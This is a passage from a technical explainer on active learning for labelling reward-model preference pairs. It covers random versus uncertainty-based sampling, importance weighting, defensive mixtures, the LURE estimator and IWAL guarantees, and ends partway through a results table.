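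Items chosen for their uncertainty can't replace random ones here. Suppose the team's reward model is right on 55% of the 800 most uncertain pairs and 85% of all the others. Its accuracy on the pool is 84.8%, because those 800 are less than 1% of it, but averaging over all 1,000 labelled pairs would give about 61%. The estimate can also be too high, as it was in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. The size of the error depends on how accurate the model is on the unselected items, which is what the team wants to find out.

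*The Practical Challenges of Active Learning* (Rostamizadeh and Kagy, 2019) describes a live project to train a model for segmenting Thai text. The project labelled two sets of documents, one drawn at random and the other selected by using a model to score and rank documents. Several assumptions behind simulated tests of active learning largely failed in the live setting, which is a good reason to keep a random sample in a real project.

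Random labels also stay useful when the team replaces its model. The uncertain items were chosen using the old model's predictions at the time. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell et al., 2019) found that training a new model on items chosen for an older one doesn't consistently beat training it on random items.

### Checking the uncertainty scores

Held-out random labels can also show whether mistakes are more common among pairs with high uncertainty scores. The team sorts its random pairs by score and counts the mistakes in each half. Suppose 200 pairs contain 60 mistakes, with 40 in the more uncertain half and 20 in the less uncertain half. The error rates are then 40% and 20%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 32 points. That interval excludes zero, so the scores clearly carry some information about where the mistakes are.

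The team can also use Wu and Xiao's measure, which is how often a wrong prediction has a higher score than a right one. If 60 of the 200 labeled predictions are wrong, chance can move the result by about 9 percentage points either way. That is too much variation to reliably distinguish useless scores (50%) from weak ones, such as Wu and Xiao's (56%).

To find the failures that a random share is meant to catch, it is most useful to check the pairs where the model is confident. Suppose 80 of the 200 random pairs have a predicted probability of at least 95% for one response. If those probabilities are right, there should be no more than about four mistakes. Twelve or more would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the team should suspect either confident errors or careless labelling. Having a second person label the apparent mistakes would help to decide which. Finding no mistakes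 would be reassuring, but the true error rate among confident pairs could still be as high as 3.7%.

### Why a training label can't also be a test

Even randomly chosen items give a misleading test of a model that trained on them, because the model has been fitted to their labels and is usually more accurate on them than on new items. A model that memorises its training set scores 100% on it and may do no better than chance on anything else. Farquhar and colleagues call this overfitting bias and distinguish it from the bias that comes from choosing items non-randomly.

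Cross-validation reduces the conflict between training and testing by letting the team use all 200 random pairs for both. The team splits them into five groups of 40 and trains five models, each on the 800 uncertain pairs and four of the random groups, for a total of 960 labels. It then tests each model on the group left out of that model's training. Repeating this with the random pairs alone gives a comparable score for the fallback, whose models train on 160 labels each. This takes ten training runs in total, and the Hoeffding bound no longer applies directly, because the five models in each set share most of their training data.

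If the team used all 200 random labels to train the model that picked the 800 uncertain pairs, every test label has influenced the training data. This leak is probably small, but the team can avoid it by setting aside some random labels for testing before the first round of selection.

Held-out labels also become a less reliable test with repeated use. If a team tries 20 models that are all 70% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 76% on average on the same 200 labels. The team needs fresh random labels to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy. Adding the old test labels to the training set would probably improve the model a little, but the team could no longer use those labels to test it.

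## How does reweighting make mixed labels represent the whole pool?

Importance weights let the team use all 1,000 labels, not only the 200 random ones, to estimate how good a model is on the whole pool. If the selection rule was twice as likely to pick one item as another, the first item counts half as much, which offsets the sampling bias. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this kind of weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

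### The weighted average

Suppose the team wants the error rate of a finished reward model over a pool of N pairs. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the model gets pair i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the true error rate is $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i$. Let $\pi_i$ be the pair's inclusion probability. The weighted estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

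With probability $\pi_i$, pair i gets a label and adds $\ell_i/(N\pi_i)$ to this sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore

$$\pi_i \times \frac{\ell_i}{N\pi_i} = \frac{\ell_i}{N},$$

and adding up all the pairs gives μ. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the team repeated the selection many times. This is true however bad the uncertainty scores are, as long as the team knows the probabilities and didn't train the model on these labels.

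The cancellation only works if $\pi_i$ is above zero for every pair. Top-k selection gives 1,000 pairs a probability of one and the other 99,000 a probability of zero. With the same error rates as before (45% in the 800 most uncertain pairs and 15% in the rest), the top 1,000 pairs contain about 390 errors. The weighted estimate is therefore 390 out of 100,000, or 0.39%, while the actual overall rate is 15.2%. Different weights wouldn't help, because the labels contain no information about the other 99,000 pairs.

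A random share fixes this by giving every pair a minimum probability of being selected. At α = 0.2 that minimum is 1 in 500, so no label represents more than 500 pairs.

A positive probability doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, though. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* warns that uncertainty sampling can give very small probabilities to items outside a narrow range of scores. If one of those items is labeled, its large weight can dominate the estimate. Zrnic and Candès describe the worst case, in which the model reports almost no uncertainty about an item it gets badly wrong.

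### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a way to limit the weights. Think of the labels as n separate draws from the pool, with repeats allowed. Let p be the uniform rule, which gives every item a chance of 1/N at each draw, and let g be the uncertainty-based rule. The defensive mixture is

$$q = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) g.$$

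A drawn item gets the weight w = p/q, and the estimate is the average of $w\ell$ over the n draws. Since g can't be negative,

$$w = \frac{p}{\alpha p + (1-\alpha) g} \le \frac{p}{\alpha p} = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.2, no label can count more than five times as much as it would in a uniformly random sample.

This limit on the weights also limits the variance. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single term $w\ell$, so that the estimate from n draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Write $\sigma_p^2$ for the same quantity under uniform sampling. Averaging $w^2\ell^2$ over draws from q is the same as averaging $w\ell^2$ over draws from p, because one factor of w = p/q turns the first average into the second. Therefore

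$$\sigma^2 = E_p[w\ell^2] - \mu^2 \le \frac{1}{\alpha}E_p[\ell^2] - \mu^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sigma_p^2 + (1-\alpha)\mu^2\right).$$

The last step uses $E_p[\ell^2] = \sigma_p^2 + \mu^2$. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) credits this bound to Hesterberg's 1988 doctoral thesis.

The bound holds for every g. The variance equals the bound when g never picks an item that the model gets wrong, which is the failure that the random share is meant to guard against. Discarding the uncertainty-based labels and averaging the αn random ones would give a variance of $\sigma_p^2/\alpha$. Even in the worst case, reweighting exceeds this by only $(1-\alpha)\mu^2/\alpha$, which is small if the error rate is small.

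The rule g usually comes from a model trained on earlier labels, so it depends partly on chance. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) proves that this doesn't cause bias if the team fixes g before making the new draws. The paper also shows that a learned rule can be unreliable without a defensive part. For any number of draws n, there is a case where the average error stays above a fixed constant. With a defensive part, and under some conditions on the distributions, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

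### Estimating an error rate from two groups

Suppose a model has high confidence on 90% of a pool and low confidence on the other 10%. It is wrong on 2% of the high-confidence items and 30% of the low-confidence ones, so its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. The rule g picks from the high-confidence group only 1% of the time.

At α = 0.2, a draw comes from the sure group with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. The weight of a sure item is therefore 0.9/0.188 = 4.8, and the weight of an unsure item is 0.1/0.812 = 0.12. The variance per label is

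$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times 4.79 + 0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.123 - 0.048^2 \approx 0.088.$$

The table compares this with the two extremes. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Random share, α | Labels from the sure group | Weight of a sure item | Variance per label | Standard error with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 | 1.62 | 4.0 points |
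| 0.2 | 18.8% | 4.8 | 0.088 | 0.94 points |
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.046 | 0.68 points |

At α = 0 the estimate is unbiased but never close to the true rate of 4.8%. About ten of the 1,000 labels come from the sure group, and 82% of the time none of those ten is an error, so the estimate is about 3.0%. If one is an error, its weight of 90 adds nine points and the estimate jumps to about 12%. The estimates average 4.8% over many samples, but the team draws only one. When that sample has no errors from the sure group, the team would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 2.7% to 3.3%, which looks precise but doesn't contain the true rate.

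At α = 0.2, about 188 labels come from the sure group. On average they include nearly four errors, each of which adds about half a point.

For this purpose, uniform sampling is still better than the 0.2 mix, although some shares in between are slightly better than both. The 1,000 mixed labels have an effective sample size of 522, compared with 28 at α = 0. The rule g is poor for measuring the error rate because it gives 1% of its labels to a group with more than a third of the errors.

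In practice, the team wouldn't know the error rates in this calculation. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the effective sample size from the weights alone, as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. This gives about 12 at α = 0 and 231 at α = 0.2. These estimates differ from the true values because the formula treats the weights as fixed numbers, unconnected to the errors, but the team could still see from them that α = 0 is a problem. Hesterberg also recommends checking that the average weight is close to 1 and that a few items don't account for most of the estimated variance.

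Every weight has to use the whole mixture q, whichever part picked the item. If the team instead gave random items a weight of 1 and weighted the others by p/g, a sure item picked by g would again have a weight of 90. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its variance per label would be 1.31 instead of 0.088.

Another way to deal with very large weights is to set every weight above a threshold to zero, as Yu, Lu and Li (2018) do in *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction*. In their main numerical test, this gave a squared error more than 100 times smaller than a defensive mixture did. However, they assume that the items with large weights contribute little to the answer. In the two-group example at α = 0, those items are the confident mistakes, and giving them zero weight would produce an estimate of about 3.0% every time.

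### Protection in both directions

The weighted average can be much less precise for a model's accuracy than for its error rate, even with the same labels and weights. Suppose the team estimates the model's accuracy, 95.2%, at α = 0.2 by averaging w for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. The variance per label is 3.32, compared with 0.088 for the error rate, and the standard error is 5.8 points instead of 0.94.

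This happens because the number of sure items varies from sample to sample, and nearly all of them are correct predictions with a weight of 4.8. The weights average 1 in the long run but not in any one sample, so the estimated accuracy and error rate don't add up to 100%.

The simplest remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Both variances are then about 0.091. Hesterberg shows that, in large samples, the variance of this normalised estimate is at most $\sigma_p^2/\alpha$ per label, without the extra term in μ², so the 1,000 mixed labels are at least as good as the 200 random labels alone. Normalising introduces a small bias, which is negligible in large samples.

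This guarantee is useful when one sample is used to estimate several quantities. Hesterberg simulated winters for an electricity company to see whether it would run out of oil, which happened in about 0.3% of them. Half of the 500 simulated winters came from the ordinary distribution and half from distributions that made shortages more likely. The mixture estimated the expected cost of shortages 238 times as efficiently as simple random sampling, and it estimated most other quantities about as well. Without the ordinary half, the estimates of those other quantities would have been about 20 times worse.

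Mixing in random items limits the damage from a bad g, but it can also make the estimate much less precise than using g alone when g is very good. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the squared error was seven to eleven times as large with α = 0.5 as with α = 0.1.

Owen and Zhou found a refinement in 2000 that also limits this loss. It uses a control variate, meaning a quantity whose true average is already known. The probabilities in p and in g each add up to 1, so the average of (g − p)/q over draws from q is exactly zero. The team can subtract any multiple β of it without causing bias:

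$$\hat\mu_\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_i p_i - \beta\,(g_i - p_i)}{q_i}.$$

If a sample happens to contain too many items the model is sure about, you can see this in the average of (g − p)/q, and the right β corrects for it. The team can estimate β by ordinary regression, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as 1/n.

For a mixture of several rules $q_j$ with shares $\alpha_j$, the variance with the best coefficients is at most

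$$\min_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n\alpha_j},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance per label from using rule j alone. He and Owen's proof is short. For the uniform part, choose β = −(1−α)μ. The estimate then equals μ plus the average of $(\ell p - \mu p)/q$. Since q is at least αp, replacing q by αp can only increase the variance, and the result is $\sigma_p^2/(n\alpha)$. The same argument works for g with β = αμ. The best β must do at least as well as both.

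For someone buying 1,000 labels at α = 0.2, this means the estimate is at least as precise as one from the 200 random labels alone or one from the 800 uncertainty-based labels alone with their own weights, whichever is better. The buyer doesn't need to know which that is. If g is excellent, the random share raises the variance by at most a quarter compared with using g for all 1,000 labels. If g is useless, the variance is at most five times that of 1,000 random labels.

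In the two-group example, control variates reduce the variance of the error-rate estimate only slightly, from 0.0876 to 0.0870, but reduce the variance of the accuracy estimate from 3.32 to the same 0.0870. He and Owen also saw little improvement in their two numerical examples, but note that the gain can be enormous in other cases. Control variates are probably worth using when the average being estimated is large compared with its variation, and make little difference otherwise.

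Li and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee. Their rule is designed to have a variance no higher than that of uniform sampling or the uncertainty-based rule, even if either were given the whole budget. Their estimate also uses the model's predictions, which can be computed for the whole pool without using any of the labeling budget. It is a form of what *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* calls augmented weighting, which starts from the average prediction and corrects it with the weighted labels.

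### Weights for a split batch

The team in the running example didn't draw its labels from a mixture. It split the batch, and the 800 top-scored pairs had no element of chance. The weights are easiest to see if the team takes those 800 first and draws its 200 random pairs from the other 99,200. Each top-scored pair has an inclusion probability of 1 and stands only for itself. Each random pair has a probability of 200/99,200, so it stands for 496 pairs. (If the team draws the random pairs first, the weight is 500 for pairs ranked below 1,000, and little else changes.)

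The estimated error rate for the pool is then

$$0.008 \times (\text{error rate in the top 800}) + 0.992 \times (\text{error rate in the random 200}).$$

The top-scored pairs make up 80% of the labels but contribute only 0.8% of the weight. If the error rate is 45% among those pairs and 15% among the rest, the standard error is 2.50 percentage points, compared with 2.54 if the team used only 200 labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The effective sample size is 206, so the 800 uncertain labels improve the estimate about as much as six more random labels would.

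The labels in the two-group example were worth much more because g spread them over the tenth of the pool that contained most of the errors. Top-k selection uses the same number of labels to measure less than a hundredth of the pool exactly. If the team wants to estimate averages over the pool as well as train a model, it should probably give each pair its own probability of being labeled, as Zrnic and Candès do. Under their averaged rule at α = 0.2, a labeled tie represents about 45 pairs, a labeled pair with a reward gap of 3 represents about 256, and one with a gap of 10 represents about 500.

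The 800 labels add little precision, but weighting all 1,000 keeps them from distorting comparisons. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the 800 labels from group 3 made the better threshold w* look far worse than w. With weights, w*'s mistakes on about 400 top-scored items count once each, and its mistakes on about four random items count 496 times each, for a total of about 2,500 items, or 2.5% of the pool. The ten mistakes by w are all on random items and represent about 5,000 items, or 5%. These are the true error rates, but in a real sample both figures would vary by chance because they rest on so few random labels.

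Weights can correct a training loss in the same way. The weighted loss is then unbiased for each fixed model, but the model with the lowest weighted loss may still be poor.

### Labelling one item at a time

In practice, teams label each item only once, and many retrain the model between labels. Both practices complicate the weights. Farquhar and colleagues handled this by calculating the weights from each item's chance of being selected at the step when it was chosen.

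Let $q_m(i)$ be the probability that item i is the next to get a label when m − 1 items already have one. Weighting the new item's loss by $1/(N q_m)$ gives an unbiased estimate of the total loss on the remaining items, divided by N. It leaves out the labelled items, so an average of these terms would be biased. But the team already knows the losses on the labelled items and can simply add them:

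$$a_m = \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_m(i_m)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m} \ell_{i_t}.$$

Here $i_m$ is the item chosen at step m. Each $a_m$ is an unbiased estimate for the whole pool, and so is their plain average.

The plain average has a flaw, because early labels appear in more of the terms than later ones. If the team labelled the entire pool at random, the first label would count almost twice and the last would count for almost nothing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore give each $a_m$ a weight of $N(N-n)/((N-m)(N-m+1))$, which corrects the imbalance. Collecting the terms for each label gives the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

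$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m \ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)} - 1\right).$$

At step m there are N − m + 1 items left, so $(N-m+1)\,q_m$ is the item's chance of being chosen divided by its chance under uniform sampling. If the choice is uniform, this ratio is 1 and so is every weight $v_m$. An item that was less likely than average to be chosen gets a weight above 1. All the weights also equal 1 if the team labels the whole pool.

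LURE requires every unlabelled item to have a non-zero probability of being selected at every step. If a fixed set of items always has zero probability, the estimate falls short on average by the total loss on those items divided by N. Top-k selection violates this condition, but Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to adapt it. One uses a softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities, which makes high-scored items more likely to be selected without excluding the rest. The other is the epsilon-greedy coin flip, which works with any selection method, including deterministic ones.

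Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's error shrinks towards zero as the pool and the budget grow together, provided that every remaining item's probability is at least some fixed fraction of 1/N. The coin flip also meets this stricter condition, with α as the fraction. A softmax gives every item a positive probability, but a very low score can make it so small that the weights become enormous.

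For the team, the coin flip gives nearly the same result as the split batch. A random pair that isn't the top-scored one has a weight $v_m$ of 4.96 at the first step and 5 at the last, so it represents 496 to 500 pairs. A top-scored pair has a weight of 0.01 at first and almost zero by the end. The estimate is unbiased, but more than 99% of the weight is again on the random labels. Labels chosen for their uncertainty can contribute more if the selection method spreads its probability over many items.

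Farquhar and colleagues tested LURE with fixed models. On images of handwritten digits, where a softmax-like rule favoured informative items, LURE removed the bias and varied no more than the unweighted average. In a linear regression with a poor selection rule, it was also unbiased but varied a great deal. They recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model, although it is less clear whether the weights help in training. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses LURE to evaluate language models with few labels, and notes that a uniformly random test set is also unbiased, so any advantage must come from lower variance.

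Choosing each item with a probability proportional to the model's loss on it would reduce variance the most. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes this as an oracle rule, since it requires knowing the losses before collecting the labels. Uncertainty scores are a substitute for those losses.

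## What does importance-weighted active learning guarantee?

A weighted loss is unbiased for any one model that the team fixes in advance. That doesn't ensure that training picks a good model, because training searches through many models and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which may be low by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that with their method, importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), the chosen classifier still approaches the best one available as the number of items grows, provided every item has at least some minimum chance of getting a label.

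### One item at a time

IWAL goes through a stream of items drawn independently from one population. A team with a large fixed pool can get nearly the same thing by going through the pool in random order. For item number t, the steps are:

1. Look at the item, $x_t$.
2. Compute a query probability, $p_t$, from the item and from everything seen so far.
3. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability $p_t$. On heads, buy the label $y_t$ and store the item with a weight of $1/p_t$. On tails, move on.
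4. Choose the classifier with the lowest total weighted loss on the stored items.

The rule for $p_t$ can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't use the item's own label. It can rely on an out-of-date model, so a team that retrains once per batch still follows the algorithm if it records each $p_t$. In practice, step 4 can use any training method that accepts weights, although the proofs assume that the method finds the true minimum.

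After T items, the weighted loss of a classifier h is

$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\ \text{labelled}} \frac{\ell(h(x_t),y_t)}{p_t}.$$

T is the number of items seen so far, whether or not they were labeled. The average number of labels is the sum of the $p_t$, which is at least $p_{min}T$. With a floor of 0.1, a pool of 100,000 items would therefore require at least 10,000 labels on average. The team in the running example has a tenth of that budget and uses a floor of 1 in 500.

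### What a probability floor guarantees

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that the set H of allowed classifiers is finite, and that no $p_t$ is below $p_{min}$. Write L(h) for the true average loss of h. Theorem 1 of Beygelzimer and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H satisfies

$$|L_T(h) - L(h)| \le \frac{\sqrt2}{p_{min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

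The right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows. If every estimate is within some distance of the truth, the classifier with the lowest estimate is worse than the best one by at most twice that distance. IWAL with a floor is therefore consistent, however bad the rule that sets $p_t$ is.

The proof follows one classifier h through the stream. Write $Q_t$ for the coin, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At each item, the estimate is off by

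$$U_t = \frac{Q_t\,\ell(h(x_t),y_t)}{p_t} - L(h).$$

These errors aren't independent, because earlier labels affect $p_t$. But dividing by $p_t$ cancels the chance of requesting the label, so $U_t$ averages zero whatever happened before. A running total of such errors is called a martingale. A gambler's total winnings in a fair game are an example, even if the gambler changes the stakes after each round.

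No single error can exceed $1/p_{min}$ in size. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales, then gives

$$P\left(|L_T(h)-L(h)| > \frac{\lambda}{p_{min}\sqrt T}\right) < 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2(\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta))}$ makes the right-hand side $\delta/|H|$. Summing this probability over all $|H|$ classifiers gives at most $\delta$, which completes the proof.

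In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, the group that uncertainty sampling never labels makes up 5% of the data. With a floor of 0.1 and 100,000 items, that group would get about 500 labels, each with a weight of about 10. Together they would represent all 5,000 items in the group, and the learner would choose the better threshold.

### Why the cost looks so high

The bound in Theorem 1 is $\sqrt2/p_{min}$ times as wide as a simple supervised bound, $\sqrt{(\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta))/T}$, for a learner that buys all T labels. Widths shrink as 1/√T, so closing the gap takes $2/p_{min}^2$ times as many items. At $p_{min}$ = 0.1 the factor is 200. (It would be 400 against Hoeffding's inequality, which has a better constant.)

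This is far too pessimistic. Suppose $p_t$ is 0.1 for every item. All the weights are then 10, so they don't change which classifier has the lowest loss, and the labels are an ordinary random sample of a tenth of the stream. The learner must see ten times as many items as a supervised learner, not 200 times as many, and it needs no extra labels.

The factor is so large because Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible size of an error, $1/p_{min}$, which enters squared. Errors of that size are rare. A label with probability $p_t$ adds $\ell/p_t$ to the sum, so the average square of its contribution is

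$$p_t \times \left(\frac{\ell}{p_t}\right)^2 = \frac{\ell^2}{p_t} \le \frac{1}{p_{min}}.$$

The variance of $L_T(h)$ is therefore at most $1/(p_{min}T)$. For the team, $p_{min}T$ is 100,000/500 = 200, so the limit is 1/200, which is also what this calculation gives for 200 purely random labels. In general, $p_{min}T$ equals αn, so the floor limits the variance about as well as the random share would on its own.

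*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) uses the variance to prove a tighter bound, whose main term grows as $1/\sqrt{p_{min}}$ instead of $1/p_{min}$. For the team, with one fixed classifier and 95% confidence, Theorem 1 limits the estimate's error to 430 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. The later bound limits it to 39 points, which is still wide compared with the standard error of at most 7.1 points.

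### Using disagreement instead of a floor

Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule for $p_t$ that needs no floor, called loss-weighting. It keeps a set $H_t$ of classifiers that are still in contention. At first this is all of H. After each item, the rule drops any classifier whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest by more than

$$\Delta_t = \sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\ln\frac{2t(t+1)|H|^2}{\delta}}.$$

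The query probability is the largest difference in loss that any two remaining classifiers could have on the item:

$$p_t = \max_{f,g\in H_t}\ \max_y\ \ell(f(x_t),y)-\ell(g(x_t),y).$$

Suppose the loss is one minus the probability that a classifier gives to the true label. If the remaining classifiers all give the positive label a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, then $p_t$ is 0.2. If they all give it exactly 0.5, then $p_t$ is zero. Uncertainty sampling would rank this second item at the top, but its label would add the same loss to every remaining classifier. An item on which the current best classifier is very confident can have a high $p_t$ if another remaining classifier disagrees.

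With zero-one loss, $p_t$ can only be 0 or 1. The rule requests a label whenever two remaining classifiers disagree on an item, so the choice is not random and every labeled item has weight 1. This is much like the methods from earlier sections that label only disputed items.

Theorem 2 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never drops the best classifier in H, and at every step T the remaining classifiers have true losses within $2\Delta_{T-1}$ of each other. The final classifier's true loss is therefore at most $2\Delta_{T-1}$ above that of the best. Apart from constants and logarithms, this bound matches the one for a supervised learner trained on all T labels.

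The floor is unnecessary because the proof compares classifiers with each other instead of estimating each loss separately. For two remaining classifiers f and g, an item changes the comparison by at most

$$\frac{|\ell(f(x_t),y_t)-\ell(g(x_t),y_t)|}{p_t} \le 1,$$

since $p_t$ is at least as large as the difference above it. A tiny $p_t$ can't produce a huge error, because it only occurs where the contenders nearly agree. If $p_t$ is zero, skipping the item changes nothing.

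The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With 1,000 candidate classifiers and δ = 0.05, $2\Delta$ is 34 percentage points after 10,000 items and 3.8 points after a million. With zero-one loss, the rule can't drop any candidate during the first 226 items, because $\Delta_t$ is still above 1. Until then, it requests a label for every item on which any two of the 1,000 candidates disagree. If the candidates are varied enough that some two disagree on every item, the method starts by labelling a purely random sample, even though no one set a random share.

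### How many labels the rule buys

Theorem 2 limits the loss but not the number of labels. That number depends on how quickly the contenders come to agree, which theorists measure with the disagreement coefficient, θ. Hanneke introduced it in 2007. Take all the classifiers that differ from the best one, h*, on at most a fraction r of the population. Let DIS(r) be the set of items on which at least one of them differs from h*. Then

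$$\theta = \sup_{r>0}\frac{P(x \in \mathrm{DIS}(r))}{r}.$$

The supremum (sup) is the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) takes the supremum only over values of r above the target error ε, which keeps the coefficient finite in hard cases.

For a cut-off on a line, a classifier that differs from the best one on at most a fraction r of items has its cut-off within r of the best cut-off, on either side. The disputed items make up 2r of the total, so θ = 2r/r = 2. The ratio can be much larger for intervals on a line. If the true interval is empty, as in the earlier example, the tiny intervals that nearly match it together cover the whole line, so the ratio is 1/r, or 100 at r = 0.01.

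Many useful classifiers fall between these cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a version of the coefficient θ that covers smooth losses grows no faster than √d for linear classifiers when the data is spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026), the first analysis of θ for decision trees, proves that θ isn't effectively bounded for them without extra assumptions.

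With loss-weighting, the average number of labels bought from the first T items is at most

$$4\theta K\left(L^*T + O\left(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\right)\right),$$

where L* is the loss of the best classifier and K depends on the type of loss. The argument is short. By Theorem 2, every contender at step t has a loss of at most $L^* + 2\Delta_{t-1}$. Two classifiers with low losses can't disagree often, so every contender lies within a distance $r = 2K(L^*+\Delta_{t-1})$ of h*. The definition of θ then limits the average $p_t$ to 2θr. Adding this up over T items gives the bound, because the sum of the $\Delta_t$ grows only a little faster than √T.

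K measures how differently a change in prediction can affect the loss under the two possible labels. It is 1 for zero-one loss and infinite for hinge loss, a common choice for linear classifiers. For logistic loss with predictions between −B and B, it is at most $1+e^B$, which is 3.7 for B = 1 but 149 for B = 5. The bound can therefore be useless for a model that makes very confident predictions.

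For thresholds with zero-one loss, the first term of the bound is 8L*T. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example L* is 2.5%, so this term equals 20% of the items. If L* is 12.5% or more, the term is at least T, so the bound doesn't guarantee fewer labels than labeling every item.

### Labels that no method can avoid

The term proportional to T isn't just a weakness of the proof. Write η for the lowest error rate of any allowed classifier, and d for the VC dimension of the allowed set. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that there are populations on which any active learner needs at least on the order of

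$$\frac{d\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels to have an even chance of an error rate of at most η + ε. Kääriäinen had proved a bound of η²/ε² in 2006, without the factor d. The new result holds for η up to 1/4 and ε up to η/2.

The proof uses a population of d distinct items. One is very common and always has the same label. The other d − 1 are rarer, and their labels are nearly random, with a slight lean toward one label. The allowed classifiers can label these items in any combination, so the learner has to find out which way each one leans. Detecting a lean of γ takes about 1/γ² labels. Here γ is 2ε divided by the rarer items' combined share of the population, which is a little over 2η, so the learner needs about η²/ε² labels for each of the d − 1 rarer items.

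A supervised learner needs on the order of dη/ε² labels for the same population, because most of them go to the common item, whose label is obvious. The active learner reduces the number of labels only by a factor of about η, so it needs on the order of ηT labels to match a supervised learner with T.

This severely limits the possible savings when labellers often disagree. If the best classifier contradicts a quarter of the labels, 1,000 well-chosen labels can replace about 4,000 random ones in the worst case. If it contradicts only 2%, they could replace about 50,000. These figures ignore constants, which can be large.

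The number of labels needed also depends on how labellers disagree. Suppose they make careless mistakes on 20% of items of every kind, and one allowed classifier always gives the correct label. A classifier that differs from it on 10% of items then has an error rate 6 points higher when measured against the labellers' answers, which is fairly easy to detect. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues prove that under such conditions the number of labels can grow only slightly faster than √T. Items whose labels are nearly coin flips, such as near-ties between two responses, are much harder, because a classifier can choose the less likely label on many of them while its error rate hardly changes.

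Letting the classifier decline to answer avoids the lower bound. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm that abstains only on items whose labels are close to a fair coin flip. It needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning or active learning without abstention, and unlike many active learners, it avoids using labels on noise. The lower bound still applies to classifiers that must answer every time.

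Earlier general bounds multiplied the leading term by the disagreement coefficient or something similar, so they guaranteed savings only when that factor was small. The bound for Hanneke's 2025 algorithm has no such factor in its leading term, but the dependence on η remains, as the lower bound requires.

### From all candidates to ten trees

Loss-weighting requires finding the largest disagreement among the remaining classifiers. For linear classifiers with a convex loss, this can be done by solving standard optimisation problems. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, with 1,000 of each for training and another 1,000 of each for testing. They reduced each image from 784 numbers to 25 and used logistic loss. The active learner did about as well as a supervised learner trained on all 2,000 labels, but requested fewer than a third of them.

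They simplified the method to run this test. They enforced only the latest limit on the contenders' losses and chose the final classifier from all of H. They also replaced the slack $\Delta_t$ with √(d/t) or 1/√t, because bounds like $\Delta_t$ are often too loose in practice. At 2,000 items and 25 dimensions, these replacements equal 0.11 and 0.022. The two worked about equally well.

For other kinds of model, they replaced the full set of contenders with a small ensemble. Their bootstrap version buys all the labels for the first tenth of the data and trains ten decision trees on resampled copies of it. For each later item, the query probability is

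$$p_t = p_{min} + (1-p_{min})\times(\text{largest difference in loss between two trees}),$$

with $p_{min}$ = 0.1. For plain right-or-wrong loss, this means that an item on which any two trees disagree gets a label for certain, with a weight of 1. An item on which all ten agree gets one with probability 0.1 and a weight of 10.

With this change, Theorem 2's guarantee no longer holds. The theorem requires the best classifier and the final classifier to be among those whose disagreement sets $p_t$. Here the final tree is trained later, on more data, and neither it nor the best possible tree is likely to be one of the ten. All ten trees may share a mistake that a better tree would avoid. Without a floor, $p_t$ would be zero for the items they all get wrong, and those items would never be labeled. With the floor, each of these items has a one-in-ten chance of being labeled, and each label counts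 ten times, so Theorem 1 applies again.

On the handwritten 3s and 5s, the bootstrap version matched a supervised tree while using 65.6% of the labels. The table gives the results on five standard datasets.

| Dataset | Error with IWAL | Error with all labels | Labels bought | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14.1% | 14.5% | 40% | 2,000 |
| letter | 13.8% | 13.0% | 75% | 6,000 |
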